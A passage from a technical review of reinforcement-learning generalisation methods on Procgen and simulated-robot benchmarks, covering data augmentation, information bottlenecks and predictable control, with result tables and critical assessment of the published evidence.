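which can differ from 1 before any learning has taken place. Changing dropout masks cause the same problem. Their method, data-regularised actor-critic (DrAC), computes the PPO objective from clean images only and subtracts two penalties:

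$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\big) + \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2 \Big].$$

The penalties train the policy and the critic to produce the same outputs for both versions of the image. Like SNI, DrAC keeps the noise out of the rollouts and the advantage estimates.

In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, training PPO directly on greyscale or randomly convolved images made it much worse. DrAC used the same changes and did at least as well as PPO. Across all sixteen games, using the best image change for each, DrAC averaged 138 per cent on unseen levels, compared with 131 per cent for direct training on altered images. DrAC averaged 127 per cent with only the policy penalty and 115 per cent with only the critic penalty.

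A version called UCB-DrAC picks from eight image changes during training. It favours those that recently led to high training returns, but also tries ones it has rarely used.

### Scores on training and unseen levels

The scores below come from Raileanu and colleagues, with the training score before the arrow and the score on unseen levels after it.

| Game | PPO | Random layer | IBAC-SNI | UCB-DrAC |
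|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.3 → 8.5 | 9.6 → 9.3 | 9.6 → 8.7 | 9.5 → 8.5 |
| Ninja | 7.4 → 5.9 | 7.2 → 6.1 | 8.3 → 9.2 | 8.5 → 6.9 |
| BigFish | 8.9 → 4.0 | 6.0 → 0.6 | 19.1 → 0.8 | 13.2 → 9.7 |
| StarPilot | 29.8 → 24.7 | 26.3 → 8.8 | 26.7 → 4.9 | 35.3 → 30.2 |
| Plunder | 6.0 → 5.0 | 5.5 → 3.0 | 6.0 → 2.1 | 11.1 → 8.9 |
| Leaper | 5.5 → 4.9 | 3.2 → 6.2 | 2.7 → 6.8 | 5.3 → 5.0 |
| Maze | 9.1 → 5.7 | 8.9 → 8.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 8.7 → 6.3 |
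| Heist | 7.1 → 2.4 | 6.0 → 2.4 | 4.8 → 9.8 | 6.9 → 4.0 |
| Average of all 16 games, relative to PPO | 100% → 100% | 88% → 78% | 103% → 103% | 119% → 140% |

Even on CoinRun, IBAC-SNI was only 0.2 points ahead of PPO on unseen levels, well within the variation between runs. It beat PPO in six of the sixteen games and lost in the other ten. Its average of 103 per cent would fall to about 83 per cent without Heist. In BigFish, it had the best training score in the table but nearly the worst score on unseen levels.

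Some of IBAC-SNI's high scores are hard to believe. In Heist, Leaper and Maze, it did much better on unseen levels than on its training levels, although the same generator produces both. In Maze, where a success is worth 10 points, it averaged 10.0 over ten runs. That should leave almost no variation between runs, yet the reported standard deviation is 0.7. The random layer also scored higher on unseen levels in Leaper. Raileanu and colleagues don't explain these results. If the cause was a fault in how they tested these two methods, the very low scores in BigFish and StarPilot are doubtful too.

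The comparison also favours DrAC. Raileanu and colleagues searched for the best weight for DrAC's penalties but ran IBAC-SNI and the random layer with settings that had worked on CoinRun, including $\beta = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ for IBAC-SNI. The scores are therefore evidence that a bottleneck tuned on one game may fail on others, but not that one tuned for each game would.

Mixreg averaged 115 per cent on unseen levels under the same protocol.

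### Why the best image change depends on the game

Random crops, which shift the image by up to 12 pixels, worked best in nine of the sixteen games. Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness and colour, worked best in Ninja, Climber and Miner, and random convolutions worked best in CoinRun and Jumper. Rotation was best in CaveFlyer, and flipping was best in BossFight.

DrAC's penalties are appropriate only if the right action and the expected return stay the same when the image changes. Mirroring the image breaks this condition wherever the agent needs to move right. Rotation probably does less harm in CaveFlyer, because the player steers a ship that can point in any direction. In Plunder, colour identifies the enemy ships, so converting the image to greyscale removes information the agent needs. The best image change isn't always easy to guess. Raileanu and colleagues point out that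 Ninja and Jumper look alike but benefit from different changes.

Cropping is a good default, so the choice of image change matters less than these examples suggest. DrAC with crops in every game averaged 133 per cent on unseen levels, not far below UCB-DrAC's 140. Choosing a change at random before each update gave only 103 per cent.

The linear example from the theory of input noise helps to explain why these changes can beat pixel noise. There, independent pixel noise penalised reliance on a 10-pixel enemy a hundred times as heavily as reliance on a 1,000-pixel background tint. Suppose that training instead adds the same random amount, with variance $\tau^2$, to all 1,000 pixels, as a crude form of colour jitter. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the penalty becomes

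$$\tau^2 \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^2.$$

The model can respond to the tint with strength 1 only if its weights sum to 1, which adds a penalty of $\tau^2$. But it can detect the enemy by comparing the enemy's 10 pixels with 10 nearby background pixels, using weights of 0.1 and −0.1, which sum to zero and so add no penalty. The random tint therefore discourages reliance on the colour scheme without making the enemy harder to detect. This works because the experimenter knew in advance that the tint was irrelevant.

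UCB-DrAC agents were less sensitive to backgrounds than PPO agents. Raileanu and colleagues replaced the background of a frame and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed, using a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The average change was 0.25 for PPO and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC.

### DRIBO: a bottleneck based on two views

A standard information penalty applies to everything in the code, useful or not. Fan and Li (2022), in *DRIBO*, use random image changes to decide what to penalise. They alter the same observation in two different ways, producing views $O_1$ and $O_2$, and assume that anything relevant to the task appears in both. If $S_1$ is the code for the first view, its information divides into two parts:

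$$I(S_1;O_1) = I(S_1;O_1 \mid O_2) + I(S_1;O_2).$$

The part $I(S_1;O_1 \mid O_2)$ is information about the first view that the second doesn't provide, so DRIBO treats it as irrelevant. The part $I(S_1;O_2)$ is information the two views share, which DRIBO tries to keep. Leaving out the dependence on earlier codes and actions, the loss is

$$-I(S_1;S_2) + \beta\, D_{\text{SKL}}\big(p(s_1 \mid o_1)\,\|\,p(s_2 \mid o_2)\big),$$

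where $D_{\text{SKL}}$ averages the KL divergence in both directions. In a VIB, the penalty compares each code with a fixed or learned prior. Here it compares the codes for the two views with each other, so a detailed code adds no penalty as long as both views produce the same one. To estimate $I(S_1;S_2)$, the program has to match each code with its partner from the other view among many alternatives. The encoder also has a memory and trains on sequences of 32 observations.

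Fan and Li first tested DRIBO on simulated robots with videos playing in the background. The training videos showed people arranging flowers, and the test videos showed other activities. DRIBO's returns were on average 25 per cent higher than the second-best method's. Returns fell substantially without the compression penalty, and they also fell when the training sequences were shorter.

The two-view principle doesn't fully explain this success. Fan and Li created the views by cropping, and two crops of one frame show much the same background, so by DRIBO's definition most of the video is shared information that the code should keep. The memory may help the encoder separate the robot, which responds to the agent's actions, from the video, which doesn't.

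On Procgen, DRIBO beat UCB-DrAC on unseen levels in 13 of the 16 games. It scored 9.7 in Ninja, 8.5 in Maze and 7.7 in Heist, compared with 6.9, 6.3 and 4.0 for UCB-DrAC. In Plunder it scored only 5.8, while UCB-DrAC scored 8.9. DRIBO's results are much better than IBAC-SNI's, but compression may not be the main reason. Fan and Li tested DRIBO without the compression penalty only on the robot tasks. On Procgen they varied only the sequence length, and longer sequences again worked better.

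### Separating the policy from the critic

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced some overfitting to the critic. They compared two levels of Ninja that begin with equivalent scenes on different backgrounds. The right first move is the same in both, but a PPO agent needed 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of 0.999, the returns are about 9.76 and 9.51. The critic can predict this difference only by recognising the level, for instance from its background. Most agents use one network for both the critic and the policy, so the policy ends up with features that identify training levels.

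PPO agents trained on more levels had larger critic errors and higher test scores, which fits this account. An accurate critic can therefore be a sign of memorisation.

Raileanu and Fergus gave the critic its own network and trained the policy network to predict advantages, which depend less on how long a level is. This method, DAAC, averaged 162 per cent of PPO's score on unseen levels. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the policy network so that another network can't predict from its features which of two frames came first. This limits information much as a bottleneck does, but it raised the average only to 164 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Nearly all the improvement over PPO came from changing how the policy and critic learn.

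DRIBO beat IDAAC in nine games, but IDAAC had the higher average because of its large leads in BigFish (18.5 against 10.9) and Plunder (23.3 against 5.8).

This work also suggests a weakness in IBAC. Because its policy and critic share the same compressed code, some of the code's limited capacity may go to recognising levels for the critic. None of these studies tested IBAC with a separate critic.

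### Learning to explore

The corner-to-corner grid experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggested that an agent generalises better if it explores where it lacks experience. Their method for Procgen, exploration via distributional ensemble (EDE), trains several predictors, each of which estimates the whole range of returns an action might bring. A wide range can mean that the agent doesn't know which level it is in, and more data won't necessarily change that. Disagreement between the predictors indicates too little experience, so EDE gives each action a bonus proportional to the disagreement alone.

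Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on BigFish and ran it five times on each game. EDE beat IDAAC on the median score and on the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, and was comparable on the mean. They also tested NoisyNet, which adds trainable noise to the network's weights to make the agent explore. It did worse than EDE but better than the other exploration methods they tested.

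Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, argue that in some games ignoring irrelevant detail isn't enough to prevent overfitting. They imagine a version of Maze in which the walls and the goal are invisible, so the image is almost the same in every maze. But an agent with memory can try to move, notice where it gets stuck, work out which training maze it is in and recall the route. When they trained such an agent on 128 mazes, it solved 85 per cent of them but did no better than a random policy on new ones. Hiding information from each observation therefore doesn't prevent memorisation if the agent can collect it over time.

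Their alternative, ExpGen, relies on a behaviour that is harder to memorise than a route. They trained one agent to visit as many different states as possible by rewarding it for reaching screens unlike those it had seen in the episode. With 200 training levels in Maze, this agent's generalisation gap was 1.7 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent for an agent trained to reach the goal. ExpGen combines this explorer with ten agents trained on the game's normal rewards. If enough of the ten agree on an action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise the explorer takes over for a random number of steps, which may lead to a state where enough of them agree.

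| Game (unseen levels) | PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |

ExpGen helped most in Maze and Heist, where IDAAC had achieved little. LEEP, an earlier ensemble method that acts more randomly when its members disagree, scored 6.6 in Maze and 4.5 in Heist. Using IDAAC for ExpGen's ten agents kept most of the strengths of both methods.

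Zisselman and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only LEEP had previously improved on PPO in Maze and Heist. But DRIBO had already scored a reported 8.5 in Maze and 7.7 in Heist, slightly above ExpGen, and IBAC-SNI's doubtful scores were higher still. The invisible maze is good evidence that removing detail can't guarantee generalisation. DRIBO's results suggest that a method designed to discard irrelevant detail can still help in these games, though its memory may have contributed.

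### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent Procgen studies have mostly sought improvements through methods other than random image changes and bottlenecks. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved a method that learns the value of each action. They limited the feedback that can inflate those values, used an ensemble of networks and reset parameters that had grown out of proportion. Under the easy protocol, their agent averaged 0.40 on unseen levels, normalised for each game's score range, compared with 0.33 for PPO. The gains were largest in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and StarPilot, while Maze and Heist remained difficult. On Procgen, they compared their agent only with PPO, so how it compares with IDAAC, EDE and ExpGen is unknown.

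*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a world model, a learned simulator of the game, on a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each game. Some of the recordings come from fully trained PPO agents, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of agents trained from scratch. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) restricts information by limiting what the expert knows while demonstrating Maze and Heist to an agent that learns by imitation.

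## CartPole and simulated robots: tightening the bottleneck gradually

The unseen levels of CoinRun and Procgen have new layouts and backgrounds but the same physics. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested whether a bottleneck also helps when the physics changes, for instance when a robot becomes heavier. Their agents did much better than ordinary ones in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and somewhat better on two simulated robots. The size of these improvements is uncertain, partly because Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the strength of the bottleneck using test scores.

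### The objective and a sign error

The encoder turns the state $S$ into a random code $Z$, and the policy chooses its action from $Z$ alone. Lu and colleagues want the highest return that the agent can achieve with a limited amount of information:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(Z;S) \le I_c.$$

They replace the mutual information with the upper bound used in a VIB, and the hard limit $I_c$ with a penalty:

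$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_S\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(Z \mid S)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

The agent can reduce this penalty by using less detailed codes or by staying in states that need little detail. Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence at step $t$. If the penalty counts as a cost at every step, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r'_i\Big) \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \beta\, \nabla D_t\right], \qquad r'_t = r_t - \beta D_t.$$

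The modified reward $r'_t$ steers the agent towards states that need little information, and the last term shortens the codes themselves.

Lu and colleagues write the modified reward as $r_t + \beta D_t$, which contradicts their objective. The plus sign would reward the agent for visiting states with detailed codes, while the last term made those codes less detailed. The sign probably comes from the paper they cite for the gradient, *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018), in which agents learn to reveal or conceal their goals. Adding the term makes sense there because a positive $\beta$ rewards revealing information and a negative one rewards hiding it. Lu and colleagues also sum the rewards up to step $t$, whereas a policy gradient needs the rewards from step $t$ onwards.

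If the same sign error were in their program, it would matter more in some tasks than in others. Suppose a code has a KL divergence of 20 nats. At the $\beta$ they chose for CartPole, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, this changes the reward by 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for keeping the pole up. At the $\beta$ they chose for the Humanoid robot, $8 \times 10^{-3}$, it changes the reward by 0.16 per step.

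### Why the bottleneck starts loose

A tight bottleneck can stop an agent from learning at all. Early in training the policy is poor, so rewards give the encoder only a weak and noisy signal about which information matters. The penalty, however, clearly pushes every code towards the prior from the first update. With a large $\beta$, the encoder soon produces nearly the same code for every state. The policy then can't react to the state, so the agent never learns which information would have helped it earn more reward.

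In some control problems, engineers can design the state estimator separately from the controller. Lu and colleagues point out that this isn't generally possible here, so the encoder and the policy have to be trained together.

They solve this by annealing $\beta$. They first train the agent with a deterministic encoder and no penalty until it learns a competent policy, then raise $\beta$ gradually. Ideally, the encoder drops a detail once the number of nats needed to encode it, multiplied by $\beta$, exceeds the reward it brings, so the least useful details go first. A single training run produces an encoder and a policy for each value of $\beta$.

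Igl and colleagues expected a bottleneck to help early in training. Annealing loses that benefit, because the agent can learn accidental features first and then has to unlearn them. Lu and colleagues write that annealing lets agents learn with a much larger $\beta$ than training from scratch does, but they report no scores for agents trained with a large $\beta$ from the start.

### Longer poles and lighter robots

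Lu and colleagues trained PPO agents on a narrow range of physical settings and tested them on a wider one, without further training.

| Task | What varied | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Pole length | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 to 1.7 |
| CartPole | Force of each push | 7 to 13 | 1 to 40 |
| HalfCheetah | Density of the torso | 750 to 1,000 | 50 to 2,000 |
| Humanoid | Mass and joint damping, relative to normal | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.55 |

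In CartPole, the agent pushes the cart left or right and earns 1 point for every step that the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical, up to 200. Plain PPO and the bottleneck agent both did well in the training range. Plain PPO failed at pole lengths outside that range, while the bottleneck agent still worked for almost every combination of length and force.

The bottleneck agent also scored above 195 in six extreme settings, with forces of 80 and 160 and pole lengths of 1.7, 3.4 and 6.8. Lu and colleagues report no plain PPO scores for these settings, and some of them are closer to the training conditions than they look. A push gives the pole an angular acceleration roughly proportional to the force divided by the pole's length. This ratio ranges from about 13 to 29 in training. In three of the six extreme settings it is either about 24, which is within that range, or about 12, which is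 just below it. Longer poles also fall more slowly, which gives the agent more time to react.

HalfCheetah is a two-legged simulated robot that earns reward for running forwards. Both agents got worse outside the training range, but the bottleneck agent did better at most densities, especially at low ones. Humanoid, a human-like robot with 17 motors, also has to move forwards. With the best $\beta$, the bottleneck agent's average reward on unseen settings was about 30 per cent higher than plain PPO's.

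All of this depended heavily on $\beta$. In CartPole, Lu and colleagues raised $\beta$ during training and counted how many of 20 unseen settings the agent scored above 150 in. The number increased between about $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$, then dropped sharply as the encoder lost information that the agent needed for balancing. The exact peak is unclear, because elsewhere they give the best value as $5 \times 10^{-5}$, five times the upper end of that range.

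A good $\beta$ for one task is also a poor guide to another. The best value for Humanoid was 160 times the best value for CartPole. Some of this difference may reflect the size of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten requires a $\beta$ ten times larger for the same effect.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

To choose $\beta$, Lu and colleagues evaluated the policy at regular intervals during annealing and kept the best one. For CartPole and HalfCheetah, the evaluations they show include the test settings. Picking the best of many test scores exaggerates a method's performance. If ten policies were equally good and their measured scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of $s$, the highest score would be about $1.5s$ too high. Plain PPO has no $\beta$ to choose, so it doesn't get this advantage. A fairer test would choose $\beta$ on one set of unseen settings and report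 scores on another.

The annealing curve also mixes the effect of the bottleneck with that of longer training, because $\beta$ rises throughout training. The best CartPole policy appeared at iteration 10,000 and the best HalfCheetah policy at iteration 3,500. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with an agent trained for equally long with the same network and no penalty.

Even if the gain comes from the encoder, the cause may be training on noisy codes rather than compression. Lu and colleagues didn't test an encoder with a fixed amount of noise. They write that their method beat L2 regularisation and dropout, but give no scores for either. Their scores are averages over 20 episodes, which give little indication of how much results would vary between training runs.

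It is also unclear whether the agent received the physical parameters, such as the pole's length. Lu and colleagues include them in the agent's input when they describe the problem, but their list of CartPole inputs contains only the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole. If the agent did receive the pole's length, the bottleneck may have helped by hiding a number that took unfamiliar values in the test. If it didn't, the agent had no memory from which to work out the length, so it must have learned one rule that works for many poles. Pushing towards the side on which the pole is falling is a simple rule of this kind, and it takes little information.

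Lu and colleagues also trained agents on three random mazes, then let them continue training on a fourth and measured how quickly they learned it. Agents with a tight bottleneck reached a near-optimal reward of 0.9 about twice as fast as agents without one, while a loose bottleneck made little difference. This suggests that compressed codes are a good starting point for learning a new maze, but the experiment didn't test whether the agents could solve the fourth maze without further training.

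### Inferring the physics from recent steps

A single rule can't suit every robot, so later methods give the agent a short memory that lets it estimate the physics from the robot's recent movements. They place the bottleneck on that memory.

Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, compress the last ten steps of states, actions and rewards into a code. The policy receives this code together with the full current state, so the penalty doesn't restrict what the agent knows about its present position. If $O$ is the ten-step history and $C$ stands for the hidden physical parameters, the encoder minimises

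$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid O)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \hat{I}(C;Z).$$

The second term estimates how much information the code contains about the physics. It rewards the encoder for giving similar codes to histories from the same physical setting and different codes to histories from different settings. Training therefore requires knowing which histories share a setting, but not the parameter values. Gu and colleagues call their method bottlenecked contextual policy optimisation (BCPO).

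They trained agents on masses from 0.75 to 2 times normal and tested them on masses from 0.5 to 2.5 times normal, so training covered more than half of the test range. In CartPole they also scaled the pole's length. The table compares BCPO with an agent that receives the uncompressed history and with domain randomisation, which trains a memoryless agent on randomly varied physics. The scores are average test returns over five training runs.

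| Task | BCPO | Uncompressed history | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 365 | 419 | 384 |
| Hopper | 1,234 | 1,477 | 1,266 |
| Walker | 1,652 | 1,742 | 1,716 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,129 | 2,178 | 2,450 |
| Ant | 1,965 | 102 | 1,685 |
| Humanoid | 2,106 | 698 | 2,018 |

By these scores BCPO was best in only three of the six tasks, although Gu and colleagues write that it dominates five. In Humanoid it barely beat an agent that cycled through four fixed masses during training, which scored 2,080. Compression helped most where the history was long and complicated. An Ant state has 105 numbers, so ten steps of history add more than a thousand inputs. In the simpler tasks the agent did better with the raw history.

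Gu and colleagues also compared annealed and fixed penalties, which Lu and colleagues did not. They tried fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and three schedules in which $\beta$ rose during training. A small $\beta$ at the start made early learning faster, a larger one at the end improved the final return, and a rising schedule gave the best balance. This supports annealing, though there were only three runs per setting. It doesn't directly confirm the explanation given by Lu and colleagues, because in BCPO the reward signal doesn't train the encoder and so can't be overwhelmed by the penalty. The values of $\beta$ aren't comparable either, because Lu and colleagues weigh the penalty against reward, while BCPO weighs it against information about the physics.

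Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, tested how much a bottleneck on the history achieves by itself. Their encoder learns by helping to predict the robot's next state, with the usual KL penalty. The full method also groups codes from the same physical setting, much as BCPO does. The bottleneck alone scored 2,810 with Hopper's mass halved and 711 with it doubled, compared with 778 and 809 for domain randomisation. Adding the grouping raised the bottleneck's scores to 3,154 and 1,349. The grouping also helped when they changed the joint damping of Walker2d and Ant, but it lowered the score of a lighter HalfCheetah from 6,421 to 5,999. They suspect that it makes the codes change too smoothly for a robot that needs fast, forceful reactions. Their method was also sensitive to $\beta$, the scale of the rewards, the length of the history and the size of the code.

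### When the same action has the opposite effect

The changes so far were gradual, so a policy for one mass often works passably for a slightly different one. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also studied abrupt changes, such as a motor wired backwards or two motors swapped. If the motor may be reversed, the same observation can require opposite actions, so an agent without memory cannot solve the problem by compressing the current observation.

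Their agent encodes a window of recent steps as eight numbers. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of other networks, uses these numbers to adjust the policy, the critic and a model that predicts the next state. Only the prediction error trains the encoder and the hypernetwork. Training uses no information penalty, but random masking hides parts of the history. On settings outside the training range, the agent beat domain randomisation by 58.1 per cent on average, and beat an agent given the true parameters as extra inputs by 11.5 per cent.

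Benad and colleagues interpret the result as an implicit bottleneck. The codes contained less information about the physical parameters than those of simpler versions of the method, yet the returns were higher. The codes distinguished cases that required opposite actions but partly blurred differences in mass, which a single policy could handle. This conflicts with Gu and colleagues' theoretical claim that a code which gives the correct value of every action must also keep all the information the history contains about the physics. The claim holds only if every physical difference changes the value of some action. If a change in friction only affects which of two equally good positions the robot ends up in, the code can safely omit it.

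The same study directly tests an explicit KL penalty. The scores below combine training and unseen settings, on a scale where each task's maximum is about 1.

| Agent | Gradual changes | Abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no memory | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| History encoder, no penalty | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| History encoder with KL penalty, $\beta = 0.4$ | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Shared hypernetwork with masking, no penalty | 0.76 | 0.80 |

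Benad and colleagues attribute the penalised encoder's lower score under abrupt changes to its Gaussian prior. They argue that the prior pulls all codes towards zero, when the codes for a normal and a reversed motor need to be far apart.

However, the prior only slightly increases the penalty for such a separation. Suppose one dimension of the code has a mean of 0.95 for a normal motor and −0.95 for a reversed one, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The sign of the code is then wrong only about once in 700 draws. The VIB penalty for this code is about 1.15 nats, compared with 0.69 nats (one bit) for the information itself. The scores also show little sign of harm from the penalty. Adding it to the plain history encoder raised the score for gradual changes from 0.71 to 0.76 and left the score for abrupt changes almost unchanged. The hypernetwork agent's advantage therefore probably comes from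 its other features. When Benad and colleagues combined those features with the penalised encoder, they saw no further improvement.

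## Robust predictable control: compressing a whole sequence of observations

A standard VIB compares the code for every observation with the same fixed prior. If a robot barely moves between two time steps, the agent incurs almost the full penalty twice for the same information. *Robust Predictable Control* (RPC; Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proposed penalising only the information that the agent could not have predicted. RPC earned far more reward than earlier bottlenecks at the same number of bits, and its agents coped better with missing observations and altered physics. The experiments did not test RPC on unseen levels, and memorising a level takes very little information by RPC's measure.

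### Two ways to need less information

Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car staying in its lane. Its camera supplies millions of bits, but steering requires only a few.

RPC relies on two features of such tasks. Successive observations overlap, so once the agent has located the car in front, it can predict roughly where that car will be a moment later, and the next image only has to supply a correction. The agent's actions also influence what it observes next. A driver who hangs back from the car in front needs much less information than one who stays close and has to follow its every movement.

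### The objective, term by term

The agent maximises its return under a limit on information:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[I(s_{1:\infty};\, z_{1:\infty})\big] \le C.$$

$s_{1:\infty}$ stands for all the observations in an episode and $z_{1:\infty}$ for all the codes. The limit $C$ applies to the whole episode, but Eysenbach and colleagues report their experiments in bits per observation. To convert between the two, they treat the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an episode lasts 100 steps on average, so 0.3 bits per observation corresponds to $C = 30$ bits.

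In place of the VIB's fixed prior, RPC learns a model $m$ that predicts the next code from the current code and action. The information cost of the next observation is

$$c_{t+1} = \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t),$$

and the agent learns from the modified reward

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\, c_{t+1}.$$

- $\phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$ is the probability density that the encoder gives the code after receiving the observation. A precise code has a high density, which raises the cost.
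- $m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$ is the density that the model gave the same code beforehand. A good prediction lowers the cost.
- $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of information. The program starts it at one millionth, raises it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

The first code of an episode has no predecessor, so RPC compares it with a standard Gaussian.

Averaged over the encoder's random draws, the penalty at each step is the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the predicted one. Suppose one dimension of the code has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty for that dimension is about 2.32 nats per step. If the model instead predicts a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.08 nats. Over 100 such steps, the totals are about 232 and 8 nats.

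The total cost isn't strictly an upper bound on the mutual information in the constraint, although the derivation treats it as one. Suppose the encoder ignores the observation and produces a random 0 or 1, and the agent steps left on 0 and right on 1. If the model predicts the two codes with equal probability, the cost is zero. But the next observation depends on which way the agent went, so the observations and codes share one bit per step. The cost limits only the information that flows from observations into codes. That is arguably the better quantity to limit, since the agent's influence on its surroundings doesn't cause overfitting.

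The encoder, the model and the policy all train on the same objective. The encoder learns codes that are easy to predict, and the policy learns to seek out situations where the predictions are accurate. The critic still receives the full observation, unlike the critic in IBAC, which shares the policy's compressed code. Because $\lambda$ adjusts automatically, the experimenter still has to choose a number of bits, but not a $\beta$ whose best value depends on the scale of the rewards.

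### Overtaking, following distance and footsteps

Eysenbach and colleagues trained RPC on two simulated driving tasks to see how compression affects behaviour. In one, the agent can overtake cars by moving into the oncoming lane. Overtaking requires detailed information about the positions of several cars, and agents with tighter limits on information overtook fewer of them. The researchers had added a 50-point penalty for crashing because the agents often crashed at first.

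In the other task, the agent has to stay in its lane, and the reward rises very steeply with distance travelled, which encourages tailgating. The agent used more bits per observation when it was within 15 metres of another car. With a limit of 0.1 bits, it stayed more than 30 metres behind other cars, avoiding the situations in which it used more bits.

Compression also changed how a simulated robot walked. The agent needed many more bits whenever a foot touched the ground, so the compressed policy took fewer, longer steps.

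These changes in behaviour set RPC apart from most of the other regularisers. Dropout, for example, acts on the network and only indirectly affects which states the agent visits. RPC directly rewards the agent for visiting undemanding states. This can make the agent safer, as in the driving tasks, but it can also make the agent avoid states it needs to learn about.

Predictable behaviour isn't always cautious. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) penalised a related quantity, the uncertainty about which state comes next. On a simulated highway, the agents stopped overtaking and their average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.05. At a roundabout, agents with a strong penalty drove through at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability and driving fast got them out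 of it sooner.

### Returns under a limit on information

To measure how well RPC compresses, Eysenbach and colleagues compared agents with the same limit on four simulated robot tasks and two tasks with images, using five training runs each. On Walker, with 0.3 bits per observation, the returns were:

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| RPC | 3,562 |
| Bottleneck with a recurrent network | 1,978 |
| Standard bottlenecks | about 530 |

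A limit of 0.3 bits per step allows roughly one yes-or-no answer every three steps. RPC also outperformed the alternatives on almost all the other tasks, especially under tight limits.

One of the two versions of the standard bottleneck included the information penalty in the reward, as Lu and colleagues' method does. Both versions scored about 530, so an incentive to visit undemanding states achieved little on this task without a learned prior. The recurrent network has a memory, so it could in principle have learned the same strategy as RPC. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that it didn't because such networks are hard to train.

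The codes were sparse. On HalfCheetah, an agent limited to 10 bits used 10 of the 50 numbers in its code, and an agent limited to 0.3 bits used two. The agent also took in more information from observations that were more valuable for earning future reward.

These comparisons hold the number of bits fixed, so they don't show how RPC compares with an agent that has no bit limit. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that policies that use few bits often earn less reward in training, and they expect this loss to be unavoidable. They add that the most informative states may be the hardest to compress, so an agent that avoids them may explore poorly. They suggest seeking out information while exploring and minimising it only when training the policy, but they did not test this.

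*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) independently tests how much reward RPC gives up. It compares RPC with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm RPC extends, which learns from stored data and gives a bonus for random actions. The comparison used both the original RPC code and the paper's own version, with 20 training runs for each of six tasks.

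| Task | SAC | RPC, original code | RPC, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 85 | 34 | 26 |
| Hopper Stand | 683 | 476 | 568 |
| Walker Walk | 962 | 951 | 940 |
| Cheetah Run | 811 | 636 | 772 |
| Humanoid Walk | 317 | 2 | 53 |
| Quadruped Walk | 738 | 598 | 842 |

The new version is the fairer comparison because it shares its underlying code with the SAC agent. It scored below SAC in five of the six tasks and barely learned Humanoid Walk, where reducing overfitting would be of little use. This doesn't contradict the original results, which came from different tasks and mostly compared RPC with other bottlenecks. You et al. also trained for one million steps instead of three million, and a looser limit might have raised RPC's scores.

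How much a tight limit reduces the return depends on the task. Jarne Ornia and colleagues ran RPC with limits of 5 and 2 bits, though without a learned encoder. The tighter limit reduced the return on Ant, a four-legged robot, from 5,640 to 2,085. On Hopper, the return rose from 2,457 to 2,667, a small difference compared with the variation in the scores.

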